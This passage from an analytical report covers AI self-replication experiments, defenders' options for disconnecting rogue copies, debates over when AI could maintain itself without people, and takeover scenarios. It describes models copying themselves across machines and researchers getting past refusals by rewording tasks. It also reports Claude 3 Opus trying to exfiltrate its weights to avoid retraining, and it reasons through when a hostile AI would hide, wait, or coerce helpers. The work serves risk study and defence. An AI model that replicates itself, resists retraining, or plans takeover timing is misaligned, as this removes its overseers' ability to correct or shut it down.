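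Progress was fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had succeeded in only 6 per cent of its attempts, and GPT-5 in none. Refusals partly hide this progress in the later results. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in about 15 per cent of all its runs, compared with about 73 per cent for Opus 4.6. But refusals are weak protection, because they were inconsistent and the researchers could sometimes avoid them by describing the task differently. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing.

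In a separate test, the small Qwen model started a chain of three copies, each made by the one before, without human help after the first instruction. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy could run without the machine that had created it.

The conditions were much easier than real ones. Air and colleagues deliberately built weaknesses into the target computers, left out the usual defences, and told the models which computer to attack. An AI in the real world would first have to find vulnerable computers with suitable chips, and few internet-connected servers have such chips. Air and colleagues consider this search the likely bottleneck, but they did not test it.

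Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He also expects companies to notice a hacker sending 100 gigabytes through their networks for every new copy. Air and colleagues reply that businesses working with AI routinely move files of that size. Both may be right, depending on the place. Such a transfer would stand out in an ordinary office, but few office computers could run the model. The machines that can are often in data centres where large transfers are normal.

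Most of this evidence concerns what AI systems can do when told to, rather than what they do unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had "not yet" seen evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Models have tried to do so in tests designed to give them a reason. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the conditions, after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it tried in 0.5 per cent of trials.

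An AI doesn't need its own motive to spread if a person releases it on purpose. Criminals and governments already use self-spreading malware, and the small Qwen model runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Force would then have less effect, because the person could keep a copy offline and release it after the authorities had removed all the others.

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic was warning that AI models might soon replicate themselves (Otago Daily Times, *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*). Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Yet according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic also removed self-replication in 2026 from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards, and OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model.

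The tests so far make a limited spread of small models look plausible, but these models fall far short of the AI in Vermeer's paper. A small model is easier to host than a frontier model but probably less dangerous. To spread, a frontier model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and then find many more chips in one place for each copy. Air and colleagues warn that both barriers may fall as small models improve and as AI systems find cheaper ways to run large ones.

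### If defenders find it early

Vermeer's pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. When a government can identify the machines involved, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres, or even a region, would be a better option than using HEMP. Isolating a data centre was also one of the "no-regret" options in the RAND exercises.

How much time defenders have depends on how fast the AI spreads. The next table starts with one copy and assumes that every copy has the same chance of producing another each hour. The middle columns assume that nobody removes any copies and that suitable machines never run out:

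| Chance of a new copy per hour | Copies after one day | Copies after three days | Average removal time that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 2 | 100 hours |
| 5% | 3 | 34 | 20 hours |
| 20% | 79 | 500,000 | 5 hours |

As with an infectious disease, the number of copies tends to fall if each produces fewer than one successor on average before defenders remove it. The last column follows from this rule. At 5 per cent an hour, a copy takes 20 hours on average to produce one successor, so defenders have to remove copies in less than 20 hours on average. Nobody knows the real rate. In the Palisade tests, each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, but the targets were easy and the models did not have to search for them.

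Companies often take longer than any of these limits allows. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a business to detect an intruder. A copy that survived for ten days would produce about 12 successors at a replication rate of 5 per cent an hour, and more than two even at 1 per cent. Local disconnection is therefore unlikely to work unless data centres watch specifically for unauthorised AI and can act within hours.

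The more copies there are, the harder it also is to find them all. If defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, they have about a 60 per cent chance of finding all of ten copies, but only about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding all of 100. They can still succeed after missing some at first if they keep searching and remove copies faster than new ones appear. They can also slow the spread, for example by fixing the weakness the AI uses to enter other machines.

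Disconnecting a data centre early costs little enough to be justified on weak evidence. Suppose that isolating one for a day costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a rogue AI were there. Isolation would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a rogue AI being there exceeds one in a thousand. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could not be justified on such weak evidence, because using one in response to a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

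Disconnecting a machine also lets engineers examine its contents, while a bomb or a fire would probably destroy the evidence and could leave the government unsure who had attacked it. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted to capture and study copies of the AI to learn where it came from and how to stop it.

Physical force would be more useful where engineers could not disconnect the AI, for example because a site's owner refused to cooperate or because the AI controlled the systems they would use to shut it down. In most countries, police could enter the building and cut the power. If a hostile government protected the site, a military strike might destroy the only copies left, but it would carry the same risks of war as an attack on that government's own AI projects.

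Defenders would usually need quick help from several companies and governments. The Palisade chain passed through machines in four countries, rented from three companies, in less than three hours. Vermeer argues that governments should agree on plans with their partners before a crisis so that each can act on its own territory. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted a private channel to China for the same purpose. Without such arrangements, there might be too many copies for local disconnection to work before officials found the right person to call.

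## Could an AI maintain itself, and would it wait until it could?

An AI that survived every search and strike would still need electricity, cooling and eventually new chips, all of which people supply today. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, considered when that might change. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls AI systems self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, they could, together with their chips, factories, power stations and robots, keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

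By this definition, an AI can have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient. If everyone died while people were still running the power stations, the AI might lose its electricity before it could build robots to take over. Cotra expects the time between having the skills and being self-sufficient to be short, because companies would automate their own factories as soon as AI could do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

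### What machines can already do

Self-maintenance takes at least four abilities, and AI systems are much closer to some than to others:

| Ability | What it involves | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting software | Moving work away from failed machines | Routine |
| Repairing machines | Restarting servers, replugging cables, reseating parts | Robots on trial, mostly under human supervision |
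| Replacing chips | Removing dead chips and installing new ones | Human work, with chips from factories that people run |
| Running the supply chain | Mining, chipmaking, construction and power | Impossible without people |

Rerouting is routine because individual chips in large groups fail constantly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run at Meta on 16,384 H100 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. If all the chips have to stop for ten minutes each time, they train for only eight minutes in every 18. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups of thousands and restarts only the group with the fault, while the others keep training. This raises the share of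 time spent training from 44 to 80 per cent.

Software also finds most of the faults. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases. But people often had to investigate errors that silently corrupted the calculations, and they took between several hours and several days to trace each cause.

Robots are only beginning to do physical repairs. Meta uses self-driving machines to move server racks and track inventory, according to tbreak. It is also testing the inventory machine for inspections, but the camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones, so people still have to check some lights. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* adds that Meta has deployed a finger-like robot that presses power buttons. In Iowa, a pair of two-armed robots has been practising with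 cables under human supervision for about a year. One employee fears that robots could replace 80 per cent of technicians, but others complain that the machines spend far too long charging.

Microsoft's robots have removed and replaced every connector on a switch used with Nvidia's GB200 chips. According to Microsoft's *CRAFT*, one of the hardest problems is reaching a socket behind a tangle of cables without damaging them, and a fully automated data centre is still a vision. The robot dogs described in Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* look for leaks, overheating and intruders, then alert human staff.

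Robots would not have to replace many people inside an AI data centre. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found only 15 to 300 workers at a typical one. Even Hyperion, the $50 billion site Meta is building in Louisiana, should have just 1,000 permanent jobs.

Neither Meta nor Microsoft describes a robot that routinely swaps failed AI chips. Such a robot would also need spare chips. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, a stock of spares equal to a tenth of the installed chips would last just over a year before someone had to make more.

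Making chips takes far more labour than looking after them. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, in jobs that include mining quartz, making chips and running power plants. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive alone, and suggests that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. But his ratings of how difficult these technologies are came from language models, so the ratings are weak evidence about timing.

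### How fast would the hardware decay?

If people disappeared and nobody made new chips, the AI would have to run on a shrinking stock. The Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how fast it would shrink. Data Center Dynamics reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. That is 220 faults among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. If every fault meant a dead chip and the rate stayed the same, the share still working after t years would be 0.91^t, or about 39 per cent after ten years.

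Other data give very different rates. Salpekar and colleagues report on a more recent run with about 32,000 chips. If each server held eight, faults in the chips and their memory affected about 3.3 per cent of chips a year. At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM, which found that 2 to 5 per cent of its AI hardware failed each month. IBM's figure covers more than chips, but an AI needs the other parts too:

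| Yearly losses, with no replacement | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 85% | 71% | 37% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 6% |
| 21.5% (2% a month) | 30% | 9% | 0.07% |

Even 9 per cent is probably too high for permanent losses of chips, because many faults don't destroy anything. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which restarting training on the same hardware solved 22.7 per cent and 73 per cent of failures, respectively. If the higher share applied to the Llama 3 chips, about 2.4 per cent would fail permanently each year, and 78 per cent would still work after ten years.

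The rate would also change with age. Meta (2024) found that some faults are most common in new servers, so a short run on new equipment may overstate the long-term rate. But old chips may wear out around the same time. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years. If that is a physical limit, hardly any would last ten. Nobody has run an H100 for that long, because Nvidia only launched the chip in 2022.

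Rerouting matters more as chips fail. If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, a copy that needs 64 of them loses one about every two months, and stops unless software can bring in another. With good rerouting and no people to compete with, an AI that began with 20 million chips would still have about 7.8 million after ten years, enough for about 120,000 copies. After a century it would have about 1,600 chips, enough for 25 copies. On these assumptions, the AI would have decades to build a factory before it ran out of chips, but far less time before it lost electricity, since grids need constant attention.

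### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten (by early 2036). Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss why they disagree so much.

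Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is poor software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Even with excellent software, a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week could not replace a human worker.

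Lee also expects a long delay between a good prototype and mass use. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise argues that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

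How soon an AI could maintain itself depends heavily on how many robots it would need. If factories make 10,000 useful robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made a million in total after less than seven years, 10 million after ten years, and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra expects an AI civilisation of reasonable size to need millions, which would fit her forecast, but Lee's larger numbers would not.

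This assumes that the robots last. If factories make 10 million robots a year, but each works for only a week and nobody repairs it, fewer than 200,000 are working at any time. Lee's emphasis on durability therefore seems right. But an AI that could repair robots using few resources would need fewer new ones, and they would not need to be as durable as a human body.

Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have never written down. He argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew the settings and faults of particular machines would be gone.

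Cotra has two answers. Companies have a financial reason to train AI on this work while the workers are still there, because the supply of chips limits the AI industry. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also study the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error. The first answer is more convincing for chip factories than for less profitable parts of the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, notes that companies may have little incentive to automate production of the thousands of components further upstream. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, so her answer again depends on how good the robots become.

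They also disagree about how many people an AI would need if it did most of the work itself. Cotra thinks a few thousand people guided through earpieces and cameras might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks many more would be needed, because the jobs that machines can't do are spread around the world. For example, if an AI needs material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The number matters for security because an AI that needs only a few thousand helpers might bribe or coerce them, but one that needs tens of millions has to keep a whole society working.

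Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots there are and how well they work. Cotra would also track the quality of robotic hands, progress in general-purpose robotics and how many people AI production still needs. Lee pays particular attention to cost and repairability. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person, so he would take rapid growth in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong.

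The data-centre trials of 2026 fit Lee's description better so far. Meta is using specialised machines, while people supervise them and do the remaining work. But a few trials in one industry can't show whether a ten-year or a 50-year forecast is more accurate, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI much more capable than the software in these robots.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how such AI might arrive. She calls AI "adequate" in a sector when it could produce something there without any people, even if very slowly. She thinks AI is very close to this point in AI research, but would still probably get stuck within weeks if it had to work alone. She expects it to take a few more years before AI systems can do the research better without people than with them. They could then learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking from far less data than they need now.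 Her route to self-sufficiency therefore depends on AI research continuing to progress without people.

### Could an AI start again from scrap?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could survive without a working industrial economy. In an online discussion, he imagined that everyone had died and one AI remained, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build and repair other robots from scrap.

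Byrnes argues that nothing essential would break in the first weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he cites reports that GPUs last for decades. The AI could keep its chips cool and free of dust, and it would find more usable chips in many homes as well as in data centres. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal under remote control. The AI would eventually need a chip factory, but this could be much simpler than today's. For example, the factory could draw circuits with electron beams, which is too slow for commercial production but uses machines that are far easier to build. Millions of these machines could make up for the low speed.

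A critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days, and that robots and other equipment would decay without their supply chains. By then, the critic argued, the AI would have lost most of its computing power, so it might need 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI didn't use the grid, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

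They still disagreed about how much hardware a capable AI would need. Byrnes assumes that one chip might eventually run the equivalent of a human mind. A current frontier model needs dozens of chips. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts at full power, and a household solar panel might average 80 watts over day and night, so one chip would need about nine panels. A 64-chip copy would need about 560, plus batteries and a fast network. Two robots would take a long time to assemble that, and the AI could not run until they finished.

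The robots could also fail before they had built enough others. If a robot lasts two years on average, it has to produce at least one working replacement in that time, or the robot population will shrink. Nobody has shown that robots can do this with scrap. Byrnes's scenario is possible in principle, but it relies on an AI that is very capable and needs very little hardware, and on robots already being in the right places when people disappear. The scenario is a reason to doubt that losing industry would certainly destroy such an AI, but it doesn't show that an AI would willingly take the risk.

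### Why waiting might be safer

AI Impacts argues that if a hostile superintelligence killed everyone without warning, as some people imagine, it would probably doom itself as well in a society like today's. It would lose the people who run the power grid and make new chips, and their knowledge. It might be able to work out how to replace them, but it couldn't be sure unless it had tried, so killing them before then would put its own survival at risk.

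Testing those skills would give people a chance to notice. AI Impacts argues that it is hard to tell whether a superintelligence is lying about its goals, but much easier to see whether it is running a chip factory. The AI could instead persuade or force the existing workers to help until it no longer needed them. But those workers are spread across many countries and companies, so they would be harder to control than a small group the AI had chosen.

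The argument about detection has a weakness, because the tests could take place in public without looking like preparation for a takeover. If companies automate chip factories and power stations to save money, they will give AI systems the practice they need and check the results themselves. Meta's repair robots are a very small example.

A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it doesn't consider the obstacles from the AI's perspective and so overlooks ways around them. Byrnes's scenario includes a few possible workarounds. These weaken the claim that killing everyone early would be suicide for any AI, but not the claim that waiting would be safer for most.

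AI systems might also wait for something other than self-sufficiency. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that they could first secure a place where people could not easily shut them down. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that many AI systems have abilities similar to people's and want to overthrow them. Training one would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running it would take about 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year.

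In Karnofsky's main scenario, AI systems mostly behave well, so people keep making more of them and giving them more responsibility. If the systems became openly hostile while most of their servers were in a few places, people could attack or disconnect those servers. The systems therefore need an "AI headquarters" first. Human allies might buy the property for them, or they might make a deal with a government. A company's own data centre could also work if the systems hid what they were doing there. Karnofsky compares them to rebels who wait until they can act together because attacking a government any earlier would be hopeless.

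An AI with a protected headquarters would still depend on the outside world for chips, spare parts and perhaps electricity. People who hesitated to bomb the headquarters could still refuse to supply it, as long as they knew what it was and most suppliers joined in. The AI would therefore have a reason to keep the human economy running and to avoid a complete break with it.

For the same reason, Yamakawa sees human labour as a source of bargaining power. People could delay AI self-sufficiency to keep that power, but he warns that this might harden a conflict with AI systems that wanted to survive.

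### What could make an AI act early?

An AI that plans ahead would have a strong reason not to reveal hostility while people could still destroy its hardware. But while it waits, people might discover its aims or replace it with another model. Suppose that an AI has a 5 per cent chance of success if it acts now, and a 60 per cent chance if it can wait for five years. If the risk of discovery or replacement is 20 per cent a year, it has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting that long and so about a 20 per cent chance of success overall, which makes waiting the better choice. If the risk is 40 per cent a year, the overall chance from waiting falls to slightly less than 5 per cent, and the AI does better to act at once.

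An AI could face a deadline because companies regularly replace older models. If it expected its successor to share its goals, it would have no reason to hurry. If it expected developers to correct those goals in the next version, it might try something desperate, such as copying itself elsewhere, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

Rivalry could have a similar effect. Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems cooperate, but systems from different companies might have different goals. Each might fear that another would take control first, which could push it to act before it was ready or to warn people about its rival. A race between governments would add to the pressure if each wanted to shut down the other's AI.

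An AI could also mistakenly overestimate its ability to run a factory, or think that nobody was watching. In experiments, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights while researchers were recording what it did, which suggests that current models don't always hide such behaviour. As AI Impacts acknowledges, an AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived. Such an AI would have less reason to seek power over everyone, but its need for electricity would not restrain it either.

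With many AI systems in use, an early mistake somewhere becomes likely. If 1,000 hostile systems each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance a year of revealing themselves, the chance that at least one does so that year is more than 99 per cent. Copies of the same model are not independent, however, because they tend to reason the same way. If one decides to wait, most of the others probably will too. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars can move from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

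The absence of open hostility is therefore weak evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, and a hostile one would hide this nine times out of ten. If it shows no hostility, the chance that it is hostile falls only to about 9 per cent. Signs of preparation may be more useful. Cotra suggests that an AI seeking power would take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps.

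### Why people might not disconnect it

People might also hesitate to disconnect an AI even while they still could. If companies, hospitals and power grids relied on it, switching it off would do immediate harm, while the danger from leaving it on might be uncertain. Karnofsky expects that people might know an AI headquarters was seeking independence and doing some unethical things, but not know how serious the threat was. They might hesitate to attack it, as they would hesitate to attack a small country.

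The more an economy depends on AI, the more likely a takeover must be before disconnecting the AI is worth the cost. As a rough illustration, suppose that a takeover would do $100 trillion of damage and that disconnecting the AI in time would prevent it. If disconnection costs $50 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of a takeover is above 1 in 2,000. If the economy has come to rely on AI and disconnection costs $5 trillion, the chance must be above 1 in 20, a threshold a hundred times higher. Someone who counts human extinction as a far greater loss than $100 trillion would act on much weaker evidence, but a company's managers may not, especially if they think the warning is false.

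Disconnecting an AI would also harm some people and benefit others. A company that disconnected its AI would lose customers to competitors that kept theirs, and a country that did so might fall behind a military rival. Either could reasonably fear that it would bear the full loss while barely reducing the danger, because other systems would keep running. In Cotra's most advanced scenario, every country depends entirely on an automated military, so a country that disconnected its own would be defenceless.

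Automation would also make disconnection harder in practice. A data centre with no staff has nobody on site to notice strange behaviour or pull a plug, although the electricity company could still cut the supply if people controlled the company. The decision to disconnect would be easier if hospitals and utilities could work without AI for a few weeks. To do that, they would have to pay for extra staff and practise regularly, and companies under pressure to cut costs may see that as waste.
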